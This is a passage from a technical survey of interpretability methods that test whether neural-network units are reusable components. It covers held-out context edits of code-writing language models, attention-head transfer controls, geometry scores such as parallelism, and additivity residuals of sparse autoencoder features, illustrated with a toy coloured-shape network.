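so leaving out one context at a time corrects the unit share for small samples but adds no new information. What makes the test stronger is leaving out whole groups of contexts. Suppose the objects come in three sizes and the experimenter leaves out only the small red circle. The medium and large red circles are still in the estimate, and in the scrambled layer they also pair A1 with B1. A flexible predictor that copied the most similar context would get the right answer without any reuse. Leaving out every object that activates B1 prevents this. In a language model, the equivalent is to leave out a whole language, topic or style of wording.

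### Editing programs with changes learned in other languages

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ran a large test of this kind with programming languages as the contexts. They describe a programming task by its function $f$ (what the program computes), its language $\lambda$, and its strategy $s$ (recursion or iteration). Their hypothesis is that the model's internal state for a task is approximately a sum,

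$$Z(f,\lambda,s) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s)$$

where $Z_0$ is common to all tasks and each of the other terms depends on one property only. If this is right, changing the function shifts the state by the same amount in every language. To change a Rust program's function from $f$ to $f^*$, one can therefore average the shift over the other languages:

$$\Delta_F[f^*\leftarrow f] = \operatorname*{mean}_{\lambda'\neq \text{Rust}}\left[\bar Z(f^*,\lambda')-\bar Z(f,\lambda')\right]$$

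Here $\bar Z$ is the average state over prompts for the same task. Christensen and colleagues call the prompts used to compute the estimate "donors" and the prompt that receives the edit the "recipient".

In the coloured-shape layer, the equivalent test is to turn a green circle red with an edit estimated from squares, triangles and stars. In the aligned layer, red minus green is +1 on A1 and −1 on A2 for every shape, so the edit is exactly the change required for the circle. In the scrambled layer, turning the circle red requires +1 on A1 and B1 and −1 on A3 and B4, but the average red-minus-green difference over the other three shapes is −⅓ on A1 and B1 and +⅓ on A3 and B4. The edit therefore moves these four units in the wrong direction, and the circle stays green.

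The experimenters also had to find out where the models stored this state. When a language model of this type generates a word, it uses numbers, called keys and values, that it stored for each earlier word. Every prompt was a task description followed by the same formatting instruction. After the model had processed the whole prompt, Christensen and colleagues blocked its access to the keys and values for the description, so any correct program it then wrote had to come from those stored for the instruction. They screened 26 models this way on 310 problems (31 tasks in each of 10 languages), and the strongest coding models still solved many of them.

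They chose the three models that did best in this screen (two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B) and added RWKV-7, which has to carry everything forward in one running state. Their control was Pythia-6.9B, an older model without extensive training on code. They picked four of the 31 tasks that the models could solve with the description blocked: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and how many are even. They then ran three tests.

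| Test | What the recipient prompt specifies | Edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | digit sum, Rust | from sum to product | digit product in Rust |
| Installation | Rust, no function | from no function to product | digit product in Rust |
| Composition | neither | the product edit plus a separate Rust edit | digit product in Rust |

Composition is the hardest of the three because the function edit comes from other languages, the language edit comes from other functions, and no donor showed the target combination. Python was never the recipient's language, since all the models write Python by default and would have passed some tests without any edit. Excluding Python left 36 trials per test, or 72 when strategy was involved. A program passed only if it gave the right answer in all six unit tests.

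Edits estimated from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits estimated in the recipient's own language. Function and language edits also combined well, but adding strategy as a third edit was much harder. Control edits, such as random changes of the same size and edits towards a wrong function or language, did much worse. Pythia showed no comparable reuse.

The sum is only an approximation, and it fits strategy least well. When a Gemma model writing Java received an "iteration" edit taken from Haskell alone, it wrote valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell than its usual Java loop. Christensen and colleagues therefore add a correction term that depends on strategy and language together, which gives a unit effect plus a unit-by-context interaction. Averaging over many donor languages reduces the influence of each donor's peculiarities, but it can't supply any correction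 specific to the recipient language.

Their strictest experiment held out more. They estimated modifiers, such as "square the result" or "double it", from donors with a different base function, a different language and different wording from the recipient's. Each model had 160 trials:

| Model | Correct programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 | 44% |
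| Gemma-4-31B | 48 | 30% |

None of the controls produced the target computation, so even a 30% success rate is clear evidence of transfer, though the modifier is far from working everywhere. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program visibly contained the modifier but applied it wrongly. A pass-or-fail readout does not distinguish these failures from edits that did nothing.

### Equal loss, different results

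Christensen and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each sequence combined one of three "functions", which set the statistics of a string of symbols, with one of eight "languages", which set the tokens that stood for those symbols. Some transformers could look back over the whole sequence, while others could look back only seven positions and so had to pass information along as they read.

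The transformers with the short window and those with full access both learned to predict the next token almost perfectly. Their losses were 0.00076 and 0.00084 nats above the best possible, averaged over three training runs. But on the composition test, the short-window transformers scored 0.99 and the full-access ones scored 0.09. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a reusable state at the place where the experimenter intervenes.

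When the experimenters gave the second network the correct prompt and blocked its access to the description, it scored only 0.08, so it had stored almost nothing at the shared positions. No edit there could have fairly tested for reusable parts, so the low transfer score doesn't show that the network lacks them. Experimenters should always run this check first, because a failed transfer is informative only if the target's own state passes the check at the same site.

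The success rate expected by chance isn't always zero. To see which function the network was using, the researchers fed it a few more symbols and examined its next prediction. Those symbols were also evidence about the function, so even random edits appeared to install the right one 29% of the time. The researchers also estimated more directly the probability the network assigned to the target function after composition. It reached 0.95 in the short-window transformers but stayed at 0.33 in the others, which is what they would assign if they treated all three options as equally likely.

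### Four kinds of evidence about an attention head

A part of a network can pass several easier tests and still fail to transfer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four findings that researchers often run together when they assign a role to an attention head:

- **Necessity.** Ablating the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read task information from the head's output.
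- **Same-prompt repair.** After the ablation, restoring the head's own original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Cross-prompt transfer.** Moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for something else makes the model do what the first prompt asked.

The study covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five families of short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, number properties, dates and clock times. Quirke selected heads by ablation, then ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family.

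The clock-time questions in Qwen looked like a promising case. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other family of questions. Classifiers distinguished the families from the selected heads' outputs with 77–91% accuracy. Restoring the top head's output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% when the output was restored only while the model answered, so the head seemed to matter for understanding the request.

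Quirke then moved this head's output from a donor question, which asked for a time some hours *after* another, into a question asking for a time some hours *before*. The log-probability of the donor question's answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. This rise alone doesn't show that the head transferred addition, because the same measure rose by 1.338 in a *same-computation control*, where both questions asked for the same operation. The log-probabilities of other candidates and distractors rose as well. The head was carrying over a good deal about the donor question in general, with no sign of a separable instruction to add.

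A *same-answer control* uses a donor that requires a different operation but has the same answer, to check whether the unit carries only the answer. Suppose a network accepts an object if it is red or a circle, and patching a unit from a red square into a green star makes the network accept the star. If patching the same unit from a blue circle works just as well, the unit carries "accept" and not "red". When Mistral answered comparison questions, patching five heads' outputs lowered accuracy from 0.730 to 0.645. The same-answer control lowered it from 0.725 to 0.600, so the first drop was not evidence that patching transferred a comparison.

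None of the attention heads that Quirke tested for transfer passed cleanly. One head in Llama had a repair score of 1.00 on questions about properties of numbers, yet moving its output to another question changed the donor answer's log-probability by only 0.001. This is strong evidence that the first three findings don't imply the fourth. It is weaker evidence that these models have no portable instruction, because Quirke showed only in limited settings that the method would find one. A known task direction raised success on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite. In one of three runs, a small model trained for the purpose formed a state that the method could override, with a success rate of 0.94 compared with 0.33 for random changes.

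This difference between filling a gap and overriding an instruction may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In the transport test, Christensen and colleagues blocked the words that named the original function, so their edit had no competing instruction to override. Quirke left the question visible. When Christensen and colleagues left the description unblocked in Mistral-Small-3.2, their edits were too weak to override it. They also edited much more of the model than a few heads. An experimenter who swaps a single unit faces the same problem if the original attribute remains available elsewhere, and should test the swap on an input that leaves the attribute open as well as one that contradicts it.

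### From states and heads to single units

Christensen and colleagues edited stored states containing a great many numbers, and Quirke moved the complete outputs of one to five heads, so neither study tested single units.

A successful edit to a whole state shows that a direction is reusable, but it doesn't show that any unit is a component, because the direction may not line up with a single unit. If someone rotated the aligned layer's activations in the way described at the start, the edit from green to red would rotate with them and work as well as before, but no unit would stand for red any longer. A failed head transfer isn't evidence against the individual units either. A head's output combines many directions, and transferring it moves all of them, so the others could mask the effect of a reusable "addition" direction.

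The design carries over directly, though. To test one unit, the experimenter

1. groups the contexts by language, topic, wording or active partner units, and leaves one whole group out;
2. measures the unit's effect in the remaining groups, per unit of activation, and averages it;
3. swaps the unit in or out in the group left out, after the selection step and with all other units fixed;
4. compares the predicted and measured effect vectors, and repeats this for every group.

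The same-computation control here is a swap between two inputs that share the attribute. If A1 is at 1 on every red object, copying its value from a red circle to a red square correctly changes nothing. But if a red unit is more active on circles than on stars, copying its value from a red circle to a red star may change the output. An effect as large as that of a swap from green to red would mean that the unit's value depends on something besides colour. Equally active random units are also as useful a comparison here as in the other tests.

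### Parallelism, abstraction and cross-condition scores

Interventions take time, and a layer may have thousands of units. Neuroscientists have developed scores that measure from activity alone whether a variable has the same code in different conditions. These scores can help researchers decide which attributes and layers to test causally.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, introduced two of them. They recorded 1,378 neurons in monkeys that switched between two sets of rules without being told when the rules had changed. The *parallelism score* measures whether changing a variable moves the pattern of activity in the same direction in each condition. For red and green in the coloured-shape layer, let $\mu_{\text{red},s}$ be the average activation vector for red objects of shape $s$. Then

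$$v_s = \mu_{\text{red},s}-\mu_{\text{green},s},\qquad \mathrm{PS} = \frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{s<s'}\frac{v_s\cdot v_{s'}}{\lVert v_s\rVert\,\lVert v_{s'}\rVert}$$

where $S$ is the number of shapes. For attributes with more than two values, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, compute the score for each pair of values and average the results. Four colours have six pairs.

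The *abstraction score* is the same cosine for just two contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, happen to define it with coloured shapes. They take the difference between squares and circles among red objects, $u_{\text{red}}$, and among blue objects, $u_{\text{blue}}$, and compute

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}$$

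*Cross-condition generalization performance*, the other score from Bernardi and colleagues, is the accuracy of a linear classifier in conditions that it didn't train on. For colour, leaving out one shape at a time, it is

$$\mathrm{CCGP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \text{accuracy on shape } s \text{ after training on the other shapes}$$

These values are for red and green in the coloured-shape layer. The classifier assigns each object to the nearer of the two class averages. The abstraction row compares the colour direction in two shapes.

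| Score | Aligned layer | Scrambled layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism | 1 | −⅓ |
| Abstraction | 1 | −½ or 0, depending on the two shapes |
| Cross-condition accuracy | 100% | 0% |

The zero and the earlier backwards edit have the same cause. A classifier trained on three shapes learns a direction that is exactly wrong for the fourth.

These scores are related but not interchangeable. Yang and colleagues show that, if the classifier's outputs vary roughly normally, its error when it moves from red to blue objects is about

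$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of blue objects along the classifier's direction and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the blue squares and circles are four standard deviations apart, an abstraction score of 1 gives an error of 2%, a score of 0.5 gives 16%, and a score of 0 gives 50%. With less noise, the error at 0.5 would be much smaller, so a high cross-condition accuracy is compatible with directions that are far from parallel.

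Papers also differ in how much they leave out of training. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) sort trials into eight conditions, four on each side of a distinction. They train on three conditions from each side and test on the other two, repeating this for all 16 possible splits. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) train with the other variables fixed at one setting and test on all the remaining settings, which is harder. Readers need to know which kind of split was used to interpret a score.

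To set a chance level, Zeng and Wang shuffle the order of the activations separately within each condition. This keeps each condition's set of values but breaks any direction the conditions share. Shuffling the labels would be the wrong baseline because the aim is to beat a representation that separates the classes arbitrarily, rather than one with no information.

These scores show whether decodable information carries over between conditions, which ordinary decoding doesn't test. In one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, Bernardi and colleagues could decode which set of rules was in force with about 90% accuracy shortly after an image appeared, but cross-condition accuracy was at chance.

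### Why these scores aren't causal

All three scores describe activations and leave out what later layers do with them. Parallelism is still 1 even if the network uses the aligned layer only for naming objects. As Guo and colleagues proved for sparse autoencoders, no statistic from natural inputs can determine how a network would respond to an intervention.

A network can also use information that has low cross-condition accuracy. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and as large or small. Only these two distinctions had cross-condition accuracy above chance in the last hidden layer. But a linear classifier could almost perfectly separate the two groups in all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits equally, so another task could have used any of these splits.

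The scores also measure directions in the whole layer, and rotating the activations leaves parallelism unchanged. A layer can therefore score 1 for colour without containing any colour units. For one unit, parallelism only checks whether the difference in activation between two colours has the same sign for every shape. In the aligned layer, A1 is more active for red than for green objects of every shape. In the scrambled layer, it is more active for the red circle than the green circle, less active for the red square than the green square, and equally inactive for both triangles and both stars. This check can quickly rule out candidates, but passing it only provides evidence about what activates a unit.

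The type of layer also affects the scores. Alleman and colleagues found that small networks with tanh units, which level off in both directions, tended to arrange their activations according to the target outputs. Networks with ReLU units kept more of the input structure and generally had lower parallelism. Yang and colleagues proved that abstraction is weaker after two common nonlinearities, including ReLU, than before them. A top-k layer might therefore give different scores before and after selection, and a low score there needn't mean that the network has no reusable parts.

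Some studies connect the scores to behaviour. Ito and colleagues taught networks one-rule and two-rule tasks, then trained them on a task with 64 combinations of three rules. Parallelism and performance on the three-rule combinations rose together during the pretraining. This is a correlation, and practice could have improved both independently.

Zeng and Wang went further and trained language models to have parallel directions. Their task also switched between two sets of rules without warning. They counted the sessions in which a model, after one surprising result, answered correctly for items it hadn't yet seen under the new rules. Training only on the geometry raised the share of such sessions from 16.2% to 43.2%, which is good evidence that something about the training helped. But the training needed the true rule set for every trial, so it also taught the models which trials belonged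 together. And because it changed weights across the network, the result doesn't show what any one unit does.

### Where held-out tests go wrong

The donor and the recipient may share more than the experimenter intended. In the main experiment of Christensen and colleagues, both described the function in exactly the same words, so an edit could carry traces of that wording along with the computation. When the recipient used a paraphrase that no donor had used, most of the edits still worked, but less often. Averaging the donors over several phrasings seemed to help, presumably because it cancelled what was peculiar to each one. In a top-k layer, comparing the lists of active units, as in the steering test, shows how differently the layer represents two wordings.

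**Averaging stored states can also remove the component being tested.** In another experiment, Gemma-4-31B saw one program for an invented function called "kanex", which adds the digit sum of a number to its number of digits. The stored state from a single example worked in 42 of 50 transfers to another language. The average of many such states worked in none of ten, and each time the model wrote a plain digit sum. The average kept the common part but lost the extra step of adding the number of digits. Single donors are therefore worth trying before concluding that nothing transfers.

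**The experimenter may be reading or editing the wrong site.** The edits that worked at the end of the prompt in Gemma and Qwen largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. Blocking the description in Mistral made the edits more successful but badly damaged the model's coding in general. Christensen and colleagues conclude that such a model might keep the same abstractions elsewhere, such as at the description itself or spread over the words it has already written. An edit to a hidden unit can fail for the same reason if the unit's value matters at one word of a text and not at the next. Before interpreting a failure, the experimenter should swap the entire layer at the chosen position and confirm that this changes the answer.

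**A combination left out of the estimate may still have been in the training data.** This is the most serious limit on what the published tests show about reuse. The small transformers were trained on all 24 pairs of function and language, so the 0.99 shows that an edit estimated from seven languages fits the eighth, but not that the network could handle a pair absent from its training data. The large models had very probably been trained on digit sums in all ten languages too. A network that had memorised every cell of the aligned grid separately would also pass, as long as it happened to connect A1 to red in all four.

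The stricter design leaves the combination out of training. One could train the coloured-shape network on 15 objects, without the red star, and then switch on A1 and B4. If A1 drives the red output directly, the network will output red. If the network has a separate conjunction unit for each pair, nothing in training would have linked the red-star unit to red, so the output could be anything.

Christensen and colleagues came closest to this when they fine-tuned models on nine Python examples of an invented function and asked for it in nine other languages. For every function, the capable models wrote correct programs in more than one of the other languages, while Pythia learned the function in Python but never transferred it. This supports reuse somewhere in the model, but it doesn't identify the units responsible. Some of the functions also had little new about them except the name. "Vantril",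 for example, is the number of different digits in a number, which the models had probably already learned to compute in several languages.

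## Do the effects of co-active units add up?

The tests so far mostly change one thing and compare the results across contexts. Another test keeps the input fixed and switches several of its active units on and off in every combination. If A1 carries red, B2 carries square, and later layers use colour and shape separately, the effect of removing both units should equal the effect of removing A1 plus the effect of removing B2. If the two units are bits of a code, each is of little use without the other, and the separate effects won't add up to the effect of removing both.

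### Two units at a time

Let $g(S)$ be the readout when the experimenter keeps the units in the set $S$ and sets the other units under test to zero. The *pairwise interaction* of units $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = g(\{i,j\}) - g(\{i\}) - g(\{j\}) + g(\varnothing)$$

It is zero when the two units together add exactly what they add separately. Two units could combine in at least four ways:

| Units kept | Sum | AND | OR | XOR |
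|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the first three patterns to explain why searches for important parts of a network miss some of them. Removing parts from the intact network reveals an AND, because removing either input loses the full point, but can miss an OR, because the remaining input still earns the point. Restoring parts to a damaged network reveals an OR but can miss an AND, because restoring only one input earns nothing.

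The sign of an interaction flips if the experimenter measures the damage from removing units instead of what the units add. Gong and colleagues measure damage, defining the interaction as the joint loss minus the sum of the two separate losses. In an OR, removing either unit alone causes no loss and removing both causes a loss of 1, so the joint loss exceeds the sum. In an AND, removing either unit alone causes a loss of 1 and removing both still causes a loss of only 1, so the joint loss is less than the sum. In the GPT-2 circuit that copies names, removing the three main heads together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined, as one would expect if the backups can take over for the main heads.

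Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated features of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and measured the effect on features in a later layer. The joint effect was 0.74 of the summed separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Among the triples, 94.1% of the effects fell short of the sum and only 0.14% exceeded it. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no AND gates, which need several features at once. But an AND gate would produce this same shortfall, since removing a second input does nothing once the first is gone, while spare copies would produce the opposite, an excess. A shortfall would also occur if the later feature's activation reached zero, because it can't drop any lower. The effects clearly overlap, but these ratios don't show why.

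*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that in some layers, ablating the two strongest French features together raised a model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each alone. For Spanish and Japanese text, the effects roughly added up. The paper calls the French result synergy, though in the table above it looks more like an OR. It might also be an artefact of measuring effects in loss rather than logits. If the right word leads its only rival by 4 logits and each feature supplies 2 of them, removing either feature raises the loss by 0.11 and removing both raises it by 0.67, even though the effects add exactly in logits.

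### The additivity residual

With more than two units, one number can summarise how badly a sum fits. Ma and colleagues call theirs the SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR. The experimenter measures $g(S)$ for many subsets $S$ of the active units, then finds the constant $\theta_0$ and the weights $\theta_i$, one per unit, for which the prediction

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

comes closest to the measurements. The residual is the share of the variance that this prediction misses:

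$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean of } (g(S)-a(S))^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}$$

A value of 0.05 means that separate unit effects account for 95% of the variation. Adding a weight for every pair of units gives $\mathrm{SAR}_2$, and so on.

For a red circle in the scrambled layer, the active units are A1 and B1, and the red logit is 1 only if both stay on:

| Units kept | Red logit | Best sum | Error |
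|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |
| A1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| B1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| A1 and B1 | 1 | ¾ | +¼ |

The four logits have a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. Every error has a magnitude of 1/4, so the mean squared error is 1/16. Dividing this by the variance gives a residual of 1/3. In the aligned layer, the four logits are 0, 1, 0 and 1. A weight of 1 on A1 and 0 on B1 fits them exactly, so the residual is 0.

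Ma and colleagues proved that the residual consists entirely of interactions, provided the experimenter keeps each unit independently with the same probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\sum_{|B|>r}\,[p(1-p)]^{|B|}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_B]\big)^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}$$

Here $B$ runs over all groups of more than $r$ units, and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_B]$ is the group's interaction averaged over the on-off states of the units outside it. The scrambled example has only one such group, with an interaction of 1, so at $p = ½$ the formula gives (1/4)² × 1² ÷ 3/16 = 1/3, as before.

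Squaring removes the sign, so an OR scores 1/3 at $p = ½$, the same as an AND, and the residual alone can't distinguish a pair of code bits from a pair of spare copies. (An XOR scores 1.) The experimenter can tell them apart by keeping each unit three-quarters of the time, which lowers the residual to 1/7 for an AND and raises it to 3/5 for an OR. But it's simpler to report the signed interactions as well.

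Averaging can hide interactions too. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) analyse a system whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are on. The interaction between any two inputs is −2 when the third is off and +2 when it is on, so it averages to zero. Each input's average effect on its own is also zero. The first-order residual does detect the interaction, with a value of 1. Aghilar and colleagues recommend recording the largest positive and largest negative interactions separately so that they can't cancel.

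The residual describes a set of units, but the question is usually about a single unit. To score A1 alone, one can measure its effect with each subset of the other units and compute the unit share from the ablation test, treating the subsets as contexts. In the scrambled layer, A1 adds 0 without B1 and 1 with it, so its unit share is 50%. In the aligned layer, A1 adds 1 with or without B1, so its unit share is 100%.

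### True components that don't add, and code bits that do

Now suppose the aligned network has to output whether an object is a red square. It can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + B_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only when both units are on. The four values are again 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the residual is 1/3, as in the scrambled layer. Yet the network has combined two good components, since A1 still means red and B2 still means square.

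The effects of components can fail to add up even in networks whose components are known by construction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examined 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs, storing each program variable in its own space. In 99 of them, no part interacted measurably with the rest of the network. The other 30 had interactions, which can arise when an operation uses two changed variables together, for example to compare two counts.

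Code bits can pass just as easily. With one logit per object, the readout is linear, and both layers score 0 for the reason given when choosing a readout. The residual also means little when the readout barely changes. The red logit of a green square in the scrambled layer stays at 0 whichever of its units the experimenter removes, and Ma and colleagues define the residual as 0 when the variance is 0. If only one unit affects the readout, the residual is 0 whatever the later layers compute, because a straight line fits any function of a single on-off choice. A report should therefore give the variance and the number of units that contribute to it.

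In the coloured-shape network, additivity guarantees a consistent effect. Switching off A1's partner leaves the network in the same state whichever partner it was, so if A1's effect is the same with and without its partner in every context, it must be the same in all contexts. This holds only if every route from input to output passes through the units under test. In a language model, most of the state lies outside those units and differs from prompt to prompt. A unit's effect could add to its neighbours' effects in each of two prompts and still push the output in opposite directions, so a low residual doesn't replace the held-out context test.

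### Sampling the subsets

The number of subsets grows from four for two units to 65,536 for 16, so Ma and colleagues tested only a sample of the subsets of their 16 autoencoder features. For each prompt, they drew 384 subsets, keeping each feature with probability one half. They used 256 of these to fit the weights and the other 128 to measure the error.

The separate evaluation set matters because a flexible model can fit noise. A simple sum over 16 units has 17 coefficients, and adding all the pairs makes 137. The pairwise model ranked unseen subsets better than the simple sum in only 9 of 18 settings when fitted on 160 subsets, but in all 18 when fitted on 224. Even with the full 384, drawing new subsets for the same prompt typically changed the estimated residual by about 14%, so a difference between 0.040 and 0.045 on one prompt is too small to interpret.

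In a top-k layer, the experimenter again intervenes after the selection step. If k is small, the experimenter can measure every subset of the active units instead of sampling. The 8 active units in a layer of Korznikov and colleagues' model have only 256 subsets. With k = 64, one would choose perhaps 16 units and leave the other 48 on. Layers should be compared using the same number of chosen units, because that number can affect the residual. In one of the small models that Ma and colleagues tested, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20.

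The 57 settings covered seven models, several layers and tasks such as copying a name, recalling a fact and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. At the main layers of the three largest models, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variation.

These numbers alone are weak evidence for components, because the main layers were fairly late in each model, where the remaining computation may be close to linear. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.055 at layer 24.

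### Rotating the units

The experimenter needs a comparison that shares everything with the units except the units themselves. Ma and colleagues put the 16 contributions side by side as the columns of a table $D$ and replaced them with mixtures:

$$D' = DQ, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I, \qquad Q\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$$

The first condition on $Q$ makes it a rotation (or a reflection), so the new contributions span the same space as the old ones. The second condition preserves their sum, so keeping all of them still gives the original activation. The later layers are the same in both cases, so only a difference between the two residuals is evidence about the units.

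A small example shows what a gap can mean. Suppose three units are active at 1, for red, square and small. Rotate them half a turn around the direction in which all three rise together. Each new contribution is then −⅓ of one unit and ⅔ of each of the others. These are the residuals for three possible later uses:

| What later layers do | Original units | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| add a point for each unit above ½ | 0 | 0.75 |
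| respond only when all three are on, with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{total}-2)$ | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| respond to "red square", with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{red}+\text{square}-1)$ | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In the top row, the later layers read each unit separately, so the units' effects add up but the mixtures' effects don't. In the middle row, the output depends only on the full combination. The rotation preserves the total, so the mixtures do exactly as well as the units, as one would hope for an arbitrary code. The bottom row is a problem because the units are good components but do worse than the mixtures, since the readout requires a conjunction. The rotation control corrects for a nearly linear network, but it can't correct for the wrong readout.

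The original features had the lower residual in all 18 published comparisons, but the size of the gap varied. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.0218 against 0.1196, and the features beat the median of eight rotations on every prompt. For comparing numbers in the same model, it was 0.0646 against 0.0656, and the features beat the median on only 54% of prompts. So the later layers seem to process these features more separately than arbitrary directions, though how much more depends heavily on the task. This is probably the best evidence so far that learned features combine simply, but it doesn't show that any one feature has the same effect in every prompt.

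In a top-k layer, this control needs at least three active units. With two, the only mixtures that meet both conditions are the original pair and the same pair in reverse order, so the coloured-shape layer is too small for it. The experimenter also has to add the mixtures to the layer's output as vectors instead of setting activations, because some mixtures require a negative activation such as −⅓, which the layer's ReLU never produces.

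That is a practical nuisance, and it also weakens the comparison. Keeping or removing a unit leaves its activation at a plausible value, but the mixtures can push the network into states it never otherwise reaches, which could cause some of their extra residual. One check would be to rotate through small angles, so that the activations stay close to 0 or to their original values, and see whether the residual already rises.

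### Putting the interactions into the model

If a sum of individual effects doesn't fit, an experimenter can add terms for pairs of units. In the 18 main settings of Ma and colleagues, this raised the average *rank fidelity* from 0.978 to 0.996. Rank fidelity is the correlation between the predicted and measured order of unseen subsets, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain, because replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse predictions in all 18 settings.

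Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features from different layers of Llama-3.1 8B, switched them on in 1,024 combinations, and recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A sum of separate effects predicted the order of unseen combinations with a rank fidelity of 0.5874, and adding terms for pairs of features raised it to 0.7790. The residual fell from 0.64 to 0.39, still far above any residual in the ablation experiments at the main layers. This may be partly because accuracy reflects the effect of steering only when the model's top answer changes.

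The gain was also uneven, and rank fidelity fell in 4 of the 14 subjects. It rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so much of this unevenness may be noise. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that when several traits of a text were steered at once, each trait became weaker as more were added. With four traits, most methods produced no trait expression or pushed the text in the wrong direction.

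Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, propose building interactions into the autoencoder itself. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature one fixed direction, so a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature add the same two vectors whether the text is about Starbucks or about a film star drinking coffee. Their polynomial autoencoder adds a direction for the combination:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\,a_i + \lambda_2\sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\,b_{ij} + \text{(three-way terms)}$$

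Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed activation, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $a_i$ is its own direction, and $b_{ij}$ is the direction that appears only when $i$ and $j$ are both active. Setting $\lambda_2$ and its three-way counterpart to zero gives an ordinary autoencoder. All pairs share a small set of underlying directions to keep the number of parameters manageable.

The learned interactions reflect more than which features occur together. Their strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary features. A language model judged about 12% of the 70,000 pairs it examined to be clear combinations of their parts. But the polynomial version reconstructed activations only about as accurately as the ordinary one, so there is little sign that the activations contain products that a sum misses.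 Steering moved the target word up the ranking for all 27 concepts tested, but Koromilas and colleagues steered with the sum of the two features' own directions. This leaves out the product terms, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they matter.

The output of a top-k layer is exactly a sum of fixed vectors, so a product term has nothing to correct there. Interactions can arise only in what later layers do with that sum. For a top-k layer, the proposal therefore applies only if the polynomial is fitted to the readout, as in the pairwise models of Ma and colleagues.

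### Interactions that come from the rest of the network

Saturation is the simplest cause of interactions that don't come from conjunctions or codes. If two units each add 1 to the evidence for red and the output can't go above 1.5, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1.5, and the residual is about 5%. If the ceiling is 1, the units form an OR and the residual is 1/3, though both units mean red.

Additivity can fail by a wider margin when units are redundant. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1 8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They tested all 64 subsets and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal (the KL divergence). With almost all the other neurons in those layers removed, the divergence was 0.06 with all six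 neurons present and 4.56 with none. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing a particular two raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20.

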